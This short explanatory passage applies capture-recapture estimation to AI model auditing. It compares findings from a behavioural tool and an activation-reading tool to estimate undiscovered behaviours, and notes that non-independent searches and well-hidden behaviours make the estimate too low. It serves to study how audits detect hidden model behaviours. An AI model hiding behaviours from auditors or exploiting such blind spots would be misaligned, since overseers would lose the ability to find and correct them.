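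Auditors could estimate how many behaviors a model has by comparing the findings of two tools, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one tool finds 10 behaviors, another finds 6, and 4 of them are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 6 / 4 = 15. The tools found 12 different behaviors between them, so about 3 would remain undiscovered. But the estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, and in practice auditors often use behavioral findings to decide where to apply activation-reading tools. It also assumes that a behavior one tool misses is no harder for the other to find. Well-hidden behaviors probably escape both tools, which would make the true number higher than the estimate.
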